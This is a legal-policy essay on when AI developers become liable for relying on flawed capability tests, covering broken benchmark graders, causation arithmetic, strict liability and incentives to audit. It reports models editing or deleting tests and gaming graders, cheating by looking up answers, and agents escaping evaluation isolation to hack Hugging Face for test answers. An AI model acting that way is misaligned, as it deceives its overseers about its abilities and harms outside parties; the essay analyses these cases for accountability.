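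Other shortcuts call for a change in scoring. Anthropic let Opus 5 search the web while answering Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. It blocked sites known to discuss the questions, had an older model read every transcript for signs that Opus 5 had looked up an answer, and marked the confirmed cases wrong. METR counts cheating attempts as failures but also published the figures under alternative scoring rules. This is more informative because readers can see how much the result depends on the rule.

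Developers also try to reduce the behaviour itself. In its review of Opus 5's training, Anthropic found that the model sometimes edited or deleted tests to pass them, and sometimes tried to satisfy the grading criteria it had inferred instead of doing the task. In the later audit, Opus 5 reasoned significantly less about how to please a grader than Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had. According to Mowshowitz, the Mythos 5.2 report also has a section on such reward hacking during training.

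Evaluators seem to learn of the general problem quickly and then fix their own copies of each test one at a time. This is tolerable for a benchmark with a dozen careful users, but it works badly for a developer that downloads the original version and assumes someone has already fixed the flaw.

### When a flaw carries over

A published flaw doesn't bind a particular developer until that developer knows whether it affects its own results. This is simplest to determine when developers share a grader. If the tests for a task require a function name that the description omits, every developer that runs the task has the same fault in its score. The size of the error still varies, because a model that has memorized the name from its training will pass.

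Two developers that report the same benchmark may also have run different tests. OpenAI used 477 of Verified's 500 tasks for GPT-5, Anthropic used 489 for one of its earlier models, and Epoch AI uses 484, each leaving out tasks that wouldn't run reliably on its computers. The tools around the model matter more. OpenAI's launch figure for GPT-5.5 on Pro was 58.6%, while Artificial Analysis gave the same model 31 points when it ran inside Codex. The two runs may have differed in several ways, including how they were scored. Because the gap is so large, neither result helps much in estimating how far a given flaw distorted the other.

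The same flaws can also appear in benchmarks that share no tasks. Verified and Pro both take their problems and grading tests from the history of real software projects. OpenAI blames that method for many of the flaws, because programmers write such tests to check one particular change, not to judge every valid solution. Any developer that built a private benchmark this way should suspect the same flaws, even though no paper names its benchmark.

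Outsiders can't check whether a private benchmark has the flaws found in a public one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 launch included a score of 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, and Ganhotra complains that the company disclosed nothing about what the test contains or who vetted it. A finding about a public benchmark can put the owner of a private one on notice, but a plaintiff would need access to the private tasks to show that they had the same flaw.

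Contamination and test recognition depend on the model as much as on the test. OpenAI's audit showed that three companies' models had been trained on some of the same answers, so a fourth company should search its own training data, though it might find nothing. Test recognition varies even among one company's models, as the comparison between Opus 5 and its predecessors shows. If a rival's model is shown to recognise a test, a developer has reason to measure whether its own model does too.

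Everyone who used a broken grader should have to retest, but a finding about a particular model should only require other developers to check whether it applies to their own models.

### Channels for sharing flaws

Most of the findings above travelled by blog post. The formal channels are newer and carry reports of a different kind of flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting problems with AI, run by developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, by public and non-profit security bodies, and by databases of AI incidents. Eight coordinate to some extent with other organisations, and nine allow public disclosure. But the survey found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could well have the same weakness. A researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models usually has to fill in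 a separate form for each, and many of the researchers interviewed for the paper didn't know which forms existed.

The forms also differ widely, with one asking for 7 pieces of information and another for 53. Some developers have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem. For decades the CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports of software flaws to the companies whose products are affected, and CISA, founded in 2018, does similar work. Both have begun to handle AI flaws, but Longpre and colleagues judge that AI reporting remains decades behind software reporting.

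Their remedy lets a researcher send one report to many recipients. The form has six required fields and up to thirty in all. Software turns the answers into a standard machine-readable file and suggests recipients based on the model named in the report. The researcher decides who gets it, from a list of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. Following earlier work by Longpre and co-authors in 2025, the form accepts flaws of any kind, whether or not they have hurt anyone. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design. So far the evidence that it helps comes from trials in which security researchers used early versions to report real flaws, and nobody has yet shown that it makes developers respond faster.

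The form also wasn't designed for reporting broken tests. It defines a flaw by the harm or policy violation that can result from using an AI system, which easily covers a model that gives out dangerous instructions but hardly covers a grader that rejects correct answers. The form selects recipients based on which model is affected, whereas a report about a grader should go to the test's maintainers and every developer that has published a score on it. That would be a modest change, since those developers can be identified from their own model reports.

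The report's contents matter at least as much as who receives it. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish the task-by-task verdicts from either audit. A developer with the list of 200 or 249 broken Pro tasks could drop them from its stored results and recalculate its score in an afternoon, instead of repeating an audit that took OpenAI five engineers per task. If publishing the list would be risky, the publisher could send it privately to the developers that used the test.

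### The delays, and a reasonable grace period

The dates are incomplete, and two of the four rows have no clear starting point.

| Flaw | First clear public evidence | Later confirmation or response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks and memorised answers in SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI's audit, 23 February 2026, after earlier criticism by others | OpenAI stops reporting at once; Anthropic footnotes memorisation but still reports a score on 24 July | More than five months for Anthropic |
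| Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro | Forum post, 24 February 2026 | OpenAI confirms the problem and withdraws its recommendation in July | Between four and five and a half months |
| Models that recognise tests | No single date | Anthropic measures it in successive reports; nobody has a full correction | Open-ended |
| Models that exploit the grader | No single date | Epoch AI, METR and Anthropic block shortcuts or change the scoring; Artificial Analysis drops Pro in mid-June 2026 | Varies with the shortcut |

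Developers took five months, but they may not have needed that long. A court that treated five months as the standard would be deferring to a year-old custom, and the stakes in these examples were mostly commercial. In the invented cyber case, a prompt retest was worth $1.6 million. If the risk is spread evenly over a year, waiting five months would forfeit about $670,000 of that, which is more than the retest costs.

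The pace of releases is a better guide to what a large developer can manage. Anthropic published the Opus 5 report on 24 July and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 39 days later. The Mythos 5.2 report was out by 11 November, 71 days after that. Each report involved many tests. A company that can do this every six to ten weeks can rerun one corrected test within 60 days, and can add a warning to an old score much sooner. A small developer that releases one model a year can't be held to the same timetable for rerunning the test, but it can still add the warning.

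Developers also revise their judgments quickly when news alarms them. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" in its July report to "low" in its September report, and attributed the change to recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. This suggests that a company can revise a published risk rating in under six weeks in response to bad news about evaluations. The news concerned incidents rather than papers about a grader, so the example probably overstates how quickly developers respond to such papers.

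A developer that replaces a discredited test quickly may choose another flawed one. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified and recommended a substitute on the same day, and about 30% of the substitute turned out to be broken. The deadline should therefore be for ending reliance on the discredited score, and a developer should have longer to choose a new test. For a test that supports a release decision, something like two weeks to check whether the flaw applies, and 60 days to rerun the test if a repair exists, would be demanding but realistic. If the publisher has left out details needed for the check, the two weeks should start when developers can get them. For a flaw with no repair, such as test recognition, the developer should rely less on the score within the same two weeks and report what it has measured with its next model.

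These periods should shrink. OpenAI notes that AI models now make it practical to inspect a benchmark's tasks in detail that was until recently too expensive. In its audit of Pro, a researcher working from AI agents' summaries rejected about four-fifths as many tasks as the engineers did. A developer with such agents could screen a test the day a criticism appears and would need engineers mainly for doubtful cases.

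## Whether a flawed test can be tied to an injury

Suppose a developer lets the 60 days pass without rerunning the discredited cyber test, and a criminal then uses its model to lock the hospital's records. A jury may well find the developer careless, but the hospital still has to prove that the carelessness caused its loss. That is hard because a flawed test usually causes harm only through a decision that somebody based on it.

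*Holding AI Accountable* (2024) suggests that legal scholars have largely avoided the question of causation because it is so hard to decide whether AI caused a given accident. It argues that they should address it, since the causation requirement helps keep tort law fair and efficient.

### From the missing retest to the attack

The hospital has to show that a sound test would have revealed the danger, that a reasonable developer would then have acted, and that the action would have prevented the attack. A civil case requires proof that a claim is more likely true than not, so the probability that all three are true together must exceed one half.

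The invented example already supplies a figure for the test, because it assumed that a retest catches the error 80% of the time. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the developer would have responded to the new result by adding a classifier, and a 70% chance that the classifier would have stopped the attack. If each figure assumes that the previous step happened, the chance that a retest would have saved the hospital is

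0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504,

and the hospital just wins. Now suppose the criminal was a skilled hacker who may have done the hard part himself, so that there is only a seven-in-eight chance that the model had the dangerous ability at all. The chance that a sound test would have revealed it falls to 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7, and the result is

0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.441.

The hospital now loses. If the attack cost it $10 million, it would recover the full amount in the earlier case and nothing in this one, although the probabilities differ by only about six percentage points.

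These figures differ from the ones used earlier to decide whether the developer was careless. There, a convincing paper raised the chance of a wrong classification to 20%, so a retest had only a 16% chance of revealing a danger. The retest was still worth its cost because the possible loss was so large. A developer can therefore be negligent for skipping a retest that would probably have found nothing. The later attack is evidence that the model was able to break into a hospital. Jurors should ignore it when deciding whether the developer was careless but use it when deciding causation.

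The outcome also depends on the kind of flaw and on how the developer released the model. All the figures below are invented.

| Situation | A sound test reveals the danger | The developer acts | The action prevents the harm | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The basic case | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.504 |
| The criminal may not have needed the model's ability | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.441 |
| Stored answers prove that the model solved 27 tasks | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
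| The weights are public, so criminals can remove safeguards | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.144 |
| There is a 40% chance that the criminal would have switched to an equally able rival model | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.302 |

A broken grader is the easiest flaw to litigate, since an expert can regrade the stored answers and show what a correct test would have found. Other flaws leave much less evidence. If nobody ran a test, for example, a hospital can't reconstruct its result. Kierans and colleagues point out that developers' opaque testing procedures make it hard to establish liability when harm occurs.

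A developer's own safety policy is usually the best evidence of what it would have done if the test had been accurate. If the policy commits the company not to release a model above a certain capability level without safeguards, the company can hardly claim that it would have ignored a score above that level. A company with a vague policy could argue that it would have released the model anyway, but its lawyers would have to tell a jury that a warning would have made no difference.

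Whether a safeguard would have worked is more open to dispute. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 route cyber requests to an older model, so the hospital would have to show that the older model couldn't have done the same work. A worse problem is that the criminal could have switched to a rival's model. If five developers all keep using the same broken test, each can argue that the criminal would have used one of the other four, and that argument gets stronger as more developers ignore the flaw.

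All of this assumes that the hospital knows which model the criminal used. A company that serves a model from its own computers can log what its customers do, but nobody keeps such logs for a downloaded copy. Ramakrishnan points out that the need to prove causation therefore gives developers a perverse reason to publish their weights, even when that is the riskier way to release a model.

The criminal's own responsibility doesn't necessarily protect a developer from liability. Ramakrishnan cites a rule from the second Restatement that a criminal act doesn't relieve a defendant of liability if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), for example, Florida's highest court recognised that the holder of anthrax had a duty to guard against somebody stealing it and using it to kill. A developer runs a cyber test because criminals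 may misuse the model, so it can't easily call the misuse unforeseeable. However, courts sometimes make exceptions on policy grounds, and *Stevens* involved a theft, whereas a developer deliberately releases its model to customers.

When no better test exists, the hospital can't prove what one would have revealed. It should instead argue that a reasonable developer that learned its test was worthless would have restricted cyber use until it had better evidence. This argument doesn't depend on a retest, so on the same figures the hospital multiplies only the 90% chance that a reasonable developer would have imposed the restriction by the 70% chance that the restriction would have worked, which gives 63%. The claim for failing to take interim precautions is therefore often stronger than the claim for failing to retest.

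### A separate duty to test

A lawyer can describe the same lapse as a failure to test the model, design it safely, or warn people about it. American law has no uniform rule on whether testing is a separate duty. In *Borel*, the asbestos case, the plaintiff won because the companies hadn't warned him. The Fifth Circuit also said that manufacturers must test their own products, which sounds like a separate duty, but the failure to test mattered mainly because tests would have shown the companies what to warn about.

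Pennsylvania's highest court took a more unified view in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a drug case. In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, the court described a single duty of care that ranges from giving a warning, to strengthening it, to withdrawing a product once its maker knows or should know that nobody should use it. Testing falls under the words "should become known" rather than forming a separate stage, since a court can treat a company that didn't test as if it knew what testing would have shown.

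The hospital may prefer the unified approach. If it sues over the missing retest, it has to prove causation by showing that the retest would have revealed the danger and that the developer would have acted. In the example with the skilled hacker, it loses because the probability is only 0.441. Under the unified approach, it could argue instead that the developer was careless to release the model without a classifier, because it should have known what the model could do. The developer's knowledge then becomes part of breach, and causation depends only on whether the classifier would have stopped the attack, which is 70% likely. But breach is harder to prove, because the hospital has to show that a reasonable developer would have known about the ability, not just looked for it. It probably can with a broken grader and 40 stored answers, but it may not be able to with contaminated training data.

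(Jurors may blur the difference in any case. Ramakrishnan notes that they typically decide breach and causation together in a single general verdict. If they consider the three steps of the losing example one at a time, they will find that 0.7, 0.9 and 0.7 all exceed one half and give the hospital its $10 million. That is a mistake in logic, because all three must be true together, but nobody outside the jury room would know.)

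Design and warning claims can also rest on product liability if a court accepts that a model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which Ramakrishnan calls the first major tort suit about chatbots of this kind, a federal trial court in Florida held that these chatbots are products. In 2023, a California trial court refused to treat social media platforms as products but let negligence claims against them go ahead.

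### Whether strict liability would close the gap

Some scholars think the difficulty of proving causation is a reason to stop asking whether developers were careless. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Weil (2024) replied to van der Merwe and colleagues, who saw tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrived. Weil wants tort law to do much more, but he doesn't think negligence is adequate for that.

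In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) compares AI cases to car accidents. If the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether a lighter car would have been safer for them. He expects courts to ask similarly whether AI companies followed established safety practices, but not whether they should have built the system at all. He adds that victims may have to identify a specific precaution that would have prevented the injury, "which may not be possible".

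Ramakrishnan describes a version of Weil's argument that applies directly to testing. In it, a model gives someone physically dangerous advice, and the victim proves that a careful developer would have tested the model more before release. The victim must also prove that more testing would have led the developer to withhold the model or add better safeguards. Connecting the advice to the missing tests is hard because nobody can trace the advice through the model's inner workings. Weil concludes that developers should be strictly liable for such harm.

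Under strict liability, the hospital would have to show that the model caused the attack, but not what a retest would have revealed or what the developer would have done about it. The developer would pay whether or not it had read the paper, so the flaw's publication would have hardly any legal importance, and most of the argument about when a duty begins would be unnecessary. The developer would also have a financial reason to retest whenever that cost less than the damages it expected to avoid. But strict liability wouldn't help a victim who can't tell which downloaded model a criminal used, and it would weaken the incentive for care where the possible damages exceed everything the developer owns.

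The hospital would also need a broader rule than SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped draft. As Weil describes it, the bill covers conduct by an AI system that would be a tort if a human did it, but only if neither the user nor an intermediary who modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The criminal who attacked the hospital intended what happened, so the bill wouldn't apply. It targets systems that commit crimes on their own initiative, such as one that begins stealing people's identities after a user tells it to start a profitable business.

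Ramakrishnan disputes much of Weil's account of current law, although Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer article, that other scholars contest it only on the margin. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when the ordinary rules would exclude a whole category of plausible claims. If a company fails to warn of a danger, for instance, victims can rarely prove that they would have obeyed the warning, so courts have developed a "heeding presumption" that lets such cases reach the jury on fairly weak evidence.

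One of Ramakrishnan's examples is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court decision by Judge Guido Calabresi. Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, this is enough to support a finding that the negligence caused the harm. Another example is *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a ship's captain did not try to rescue a crew member who had fallen overboard. The man had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing, so a search might well have failed, but the court still ordered full damages.

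A version of the heeding presumption would suit capability tests. A court could presume that a developer would have acted on a correct result, which raises the 0.9 in the example to 1. In the skilled hacker's case, the probability would then be 0.7 × 1 × 0.7, or 0.49, just short of more likely than not. The rule in *Zuchowicz* would help the hospital more. Skipping the retest was careless because it increased the chance that criminals would misuse the model, and a criminal did misuse it, so a judge applying the rule could let the jury decide causation.

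Ramakrishnan explains, however, that judges tend to relax the rules on causation when the evidence of negligence is strong, and he accepts that Calabresi's rule may be unusually generous to plaintiffs. A developer that ignored a replicated finding for six months can expect little sympathy. But if a developer spent three weeks checking an unconfirmed preprint, the evidence of negligence is thin, and the hospital would probably have to prove causation in full. A duty that began on the day of publication would therefore create many technical breaches for which few victims could recover anything.

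Ramakrishnan is more persuasive than Weil about developers that ignored a clear warning. Weil's objection is harder to answer where nobody can name a precaution that would have worked, but even then a court can find that releasing the model was itself negligent. Ramakrishnan quotes the judge Lord Reid, who wrote in 1951 that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. Ramakrishnan also warns that a developer that defended itself by saying it couldn't reduce an egregious risk would invite punitive damages. He found no case in which an AI developer had called a model's dangerous behaviour impossible to predict or prevent. The developers had all argued that they took reasonable precautions.

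### Testing as a defence

*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025, shows how developers make that argument. The case concerns a boy who killed himself after talking with ChatGPT. In its November answer, quoted by Ramakrishnan, OpenAI said it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health". OpenAI also said its published safety scorecard showed that the model had passed.

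When a developer cites a passed test in its defence, the other side has a reason to attack the test. If a researcher had shown that the mental health evaluation missed dangerous conversations, the family's lawyers could use that finding to rebut OpenAI's claim of reasonable care. Because they would be rebutting a defence, they wouldn't first have to prove that a better test would have saved the boy. A flaw discovered after his death, though, would be weak evidence of how carefully OpenAI acted before it. Discrediting the test would also help to prove only breach, not causation. It wouldn't rebut OpenAI's causation argument, which alleges that the boy had a pre-existing mental illness.

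In court, a published flaw may be used most often to rebut a developer's best defense. That gives developers a reason to stop citing a discredited test even if no law requires them to rerun it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, testing itself caused the damage. During OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, experimental models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Agents running on those models then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California says there were about 700 agents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity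 test, and said they had accessed five customer datasets.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them with too little oversight in a "flawed and exploitable" environment. He also claims that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

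Causation is much simpler to argue here than in the hospital's case. The flaw was in the test's isolation, so the damage didn't depend on a misleading score or a release decision. OpenAI would struggle to deny that an environment with no route to the internet would have prevented the attack. Published evidence that a widely used test environment leaks therefore exposes every other developer that uses it to a much greater risk from a lawsuit than a paper about a flawed grader would. Those developers should also act faster, because the next run could injure someone.

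California doesn't rely on negligence. Xinhua lists two legal claims:

- violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices;
- public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community or a substantial number of people share.

The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI has admitted to his office losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties for both defendants would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The count could be vastly higher if it were based on how many people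 a misleading statement reached, but OpenAI probably has more reason to worry about the court orders.

The other half of the case concerns what OpenAI told the public. Bonta alleges that the company assured them it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own policies. According to Xinhua, he also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026, so these remain allegations.

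### "Every major AI lab"

The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said California seemed to be singling out the company over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. Boone adds that Pusateri pointed to what OpenAI had done since July, including publishing independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

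As a legal argument, Pusateri's remark is a fairly weak appeal to custom. Custom helps a defendant when it shows that other careful companies take the same precautions, but he said that they face the same problem. Two developers may both have agents that try to escape, while only one cuts off the internet and watches the logs. To use his remark as evidence of reasonable care, OpenAI would have to show how its competitors isolated and monitored their own tests in July 2026. Even then, a court could find that the whole industry was careless, as courts have been free to do since *The T.J. Hooper*.

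The remark may help California. If every major laboratory had identified the problem before July, OpenAI could hardly call the attack unforeseeable, and foreseeability is central to Bonta's case. If the other laboratories identified it only afterwards, perhaps because of the attack, the remark is less damaging to OpenAI but still does not excuse the company.

Industry custom is an even weaker defense against a claim of deception. If five companies all overstated how closely they watched their agents, all five statements would be misleading. The complaint that California singled out OpenAI is about fairness between competitors. It has some political force, since a judgment against one company would leave its rivals free to carry on.

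Another lawsuit removes much of that unfairness. Four days before California sued, several non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes other incidents, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. It cites an ABC News headline that attributes the report to an Anthropic model. The groups treat the shared problem as a reason to hold all five companies responsible. But they also allege that no reliable method exists to control these systems, which makes it difficult to say what a careful developer should have done, short of stopping. They argue that the companies must be stopped. A court may be reluctant to order anything so drastic, although Lord Reid reached a similar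 conclusion about cricket.

### Publishing a score known to be unreliable

The misleading-statement claims also matter for ordinary evaluation flaws, because they may not require that anyone was hurt. Suppose the developer learns that its grader was broken but keeps advertising that its model solved only 18 of the 40 cyber tasks. There can be no negligence claim because nobody has yet attacked the hospital, but the developer is telling customers something it has reason to believe is misleading.

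The developer might reply that the number is true, since the program did count 18 correct answers. But a true count becomes misleading when the developer uses it to support a conclusion, for example that the model is below the company's threshold for dangerous cyber ability. A state attorney general can then use the paper about the grader to show that the conclusion lacks support and, if the developer's staff read the paper, that the company knew.

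Florida's case against OpenAI relies on a similar theory of concealment. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of hiding serious risks of ChatGPT and ignoring internal and external safety warnings. The state sued under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and under common law. A published criticism of a safety test is one such external warning. But ignoring a warning isn't in itself deception, so the state would still need to identify what the company told consumers and explain how that misled them.

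Investors might also sue. American securities law lets them recover losses caused by false or misleading statements that would have mattered to a reasonable investor, so the injury can be a fall in the share price rather than physical harm. For statements made in the ordinary course of business, investors generally have to prove that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless about it. A memo discussing the broken grader would be useful evidence of this. It would be harder to prove that one cyber score mattered to investors, unless the company had presented it as a reason to think its main product was safe.

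Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes the registration statement that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the risk. Such a warning protects the company against investors who later complain that it hid the danger, but it also gives people suing over an injury some evidence that the company foresaw the danger.

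California's AI transparency statute, SB 53, is the closest fit because it bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban applies to every developer of frontier models, although only large ones face civil penalties. A statement about a discredited cyber or weapons test could fall within the ban, but one about an inflated coding score probably couldn't. The Unfair Competition Law might be available too, because it also covers "unlawful" practices, and a state lawyer could argue that breaking SB 53 is one.

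None of these laws would do much for the hospital, because penalties go to the state, restitution goes to people who paid the developer, and securities damages go to shareholders. The laws can still make a developer correct a score before anybody relies on it, and a correction costs far less than a retest. Their main weakness is that they apply only to what developers say, so a company that never published its cyber score has nothing to correct, even if its staff relied on a badly misleading result.

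## Whether a duty leads developers to publish flaws or stop looking

A duty to act on known flaws could leave the public aware of fewer flaws. A company that never publishes its test results avoids the laws on misleading statements, and one that never checks its tests may avoid much more legal liability. The duty's effect depends on three separate decisions by the developer: whether to search its tests for flaws, whether to repair them, and whether to disclose them. A single legal rule can encourage repair while discouraging developers from searching.

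### The price of looking

Suppose the developer of the imagined cyber model is deciding whether to audit its 40-task test, which nobody has yet criticised. The audit costs $100,000. There is an even chance that the test has a serious flaw, which the audit would find. Repairing the flaw costs $600,000, which covers the corrected grader, the $400,000 retest and some extra safeguards. A developer that repairs the flaw owes nothing more.

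If the developer leaves the flaw in place and courts hold it responsible, it can expect to pay 20, or $2 million. This is the figure worked out earlier for a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous. A developer that finds the flaw will therefore repair it, and auditing costs on average

1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.

If courts hold developers responsible only for flaws they actually knew about, a developer can avoid liability by not looking. A developer that cares only about money won't audit, even if an audit costing 4 would save other people an expected loss of 10.

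Now suppose that courts also punish a failure to search, provided the injured person can prove that a reasonable search would have found the flaw. If the chance of proving this is q, not looking costs

0.5 × 20 × q = 10q,

so auditing pays only if q is above 0.4. With a broken grader, the rejected answers are sitting in the developer's files, and q might be 0.9. With contamination, the evidence is buried in the training data, and q might be 0.2. The same duty would lead the developer to check its grader but not its training data.

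The threshold of 0.4 is sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Cost of auditing | Cost of not looking | Auditing pays if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10q | 0.40 |
| The audit is free | 3 | 10q | 0.30 |
| Only one test in ten has a flaw | 1.6 | 2q | 0.80 |
| A repair costs 12 | 7 | 10q | 0.70 |
| The developer still owes 4 after a repair | 6 | 10q | 0.60 |
| A developer that didn't look owes an extra 10 | 4 | 15q | 0.27 |

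Even if audits were free, a developer would audit only if it expected to lose at least three lawsuits in ten, because most of the cost of looking for flaws comes from repairing them. AI agents that make audits cheap will therefore help less than one might hope. The duty also works poorly for tests with a good reputation. If one test in ten has a flaw, an audit that costs 1 still saves society 0.1 × (20 − 6) = 1.4, but a developer will pay for it only if it expects to lose at least four lawsuits in five.

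The developer's choice is easier to influence once it has found a flaw. It compares the repair cost of 6 with 20 times the chance that somebody can prove it knew about the flaw, and makes the repair if that chance is above 0.3. A written audit report makes the proof nearly certain, while a spoken conversation leaves little evidence. A duty that depends on actual knowledge therefore encourages developers to repair the flaws they find but discourages them from writing reports about them.

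### Punishing ignorance

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) analysed how liability rules affect whether people find out how dangerous an activity is. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises Shavell's finding that strict liability leads people to gather the right amount of information, because they pay for the harm whether or not they knew about it. Under negligence, whether they do so depends on the details of the rule.

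Shavell considered one version, "complete" negligence, in which failing to become informed is negligent in itself, however careful the person was otherwise. In the cyber example, the hospital would then have to prove only that the developer hadn't audited the test, which is easy, so q would be close to 1 and not looking would cost nearly 10. A rule that judges people by what they actually knew gives them no such reason to look.

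A negligence rule can even encourage too much investigation. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite Kaplow and Shavell's argument that people who meet the legal standard escape all liability, so learning how to meet it is worth more to them than to society. If repairing the test would prevent only half of the expected harm, the developer would still save the full 20, while the public would save 10.

These results assume that nobody has insurance, and Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can change them. Suppose q is 0.45. An insurer that charges a fair price would charge 4.5 to cover a developer that doesn't look for flaws. A developer that audits pays 1 if the test is sound and 7 if it isn't, or 4 on average. A cautious company may prefer a certain 4.5 to a gamble between 1 and 7, even though the gamble is cheaper on average. A large developer would hardly notice the $600,000 difference between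 those two outcomes, so this matters mainly to small ones.

An insurer can remove the problem by designing a better policy. Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe one for strict liability in which everyone pays the same premium and the insurer reimburses policyholders who discover a serious risk for the extra care it requires. An insurer of AI developers could similarly pay for the retest when an audit finds a broken grader. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer did the retest properly. Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model assumes that it can, but a retest with poor elicitation can look much like a good one.

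### Chemicals that nobody tested

The best-known evidence that liability discourages testing comes from toxic products. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. She partly blames the legal rules for proving causation. Somebody who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical needs scientific research linking the two before suing. The manufacturer is in the best position to do that research, but if it finds a danger, it has supplied the plaintiff's evidence. If it does no research, probably nobody else will.

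A manufacturer might accept that risk if good testing reliably protected it in court, but Wagner says it doesn't. This matches the table row where the developer still owes something after a repair. If a jury is likely to punish the company anyway, the threshold for looking rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

The 80% figure shows how little manufacturers tested under this law, which is consistent with Wagner's theory. But it doesn't measure the effect of tort law, because it doesn't show how much more they would have tested under a different law. Wagner also blames failures in the market and in regulation. She noted that nobody seemed to have studied how liability rules affect safety testing for delayed harms, either empirically or through a systematic analysis of the cases.

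Her argument applies only partly to AI. She says it may not hold where an injury appears immediately after exposure, because causation is then much easier to prove. The hospital knows at once that somebody has locked its records. But if the criminal used a downloaded model, identifying the model may be as hard as identifying the chemical that caused a cancer.

AI developers also have commercial reasons to test that a maker of crayons or hair dye may lack. Staff need scores to improve the next model, and customers want to see them. But these reasons encourage developers to find only some flaws. A developer whose model gets an unfairly low coding score wants to know why, because fixing the grader will make the model look better. If the same kind of fault lowers the model's score on a cyberattack test, finding it brings extra safeguards, delay and perhaps a lawsuit. Developers' energetic correction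 of coding benchmarks therefore may not show that they are willing to look for bad news.

Wagner's distinction between two kinds of ignorance helps in deciding what a duty to search should require. Some uncertainty is preventable and exists only because a company hasn't paid for the research. Other questions are "trans-scientific", the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term for questions that people can put to science but science can't answer. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to dose three million animals and keep another three million as controls.

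Developers can prevent ignorance about a broken grader. Ignorance about whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test is at present closer to the kind nobody can prevent, although evaluators can measure part of the effect. AI developers can also do some research that toxicologists can't. Nobody can breed six million mice for one study, but a developer can run as many copies of a model as it can pay for. If a certain failure never occurs in 3,000 sessions, its rate is below about one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, and three million such sessions would bring that limit down to about one in a million. A court should therefore accept "nobody could have known" less readily from an AI developer than from a chemical company.

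*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) proposes making corporations rigorously investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning. The proposal builds on Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy", which would use tort law to produce missing information about causes. An equivalent for AI might let the hospital demand an audit of the cyber test, at the developer's expense, before having to prove what the audit would show. The developer would then gain less by not looking for flaws, since the audit would happen anyway if somebody sued.

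### Why changing the liability rule isn't enough

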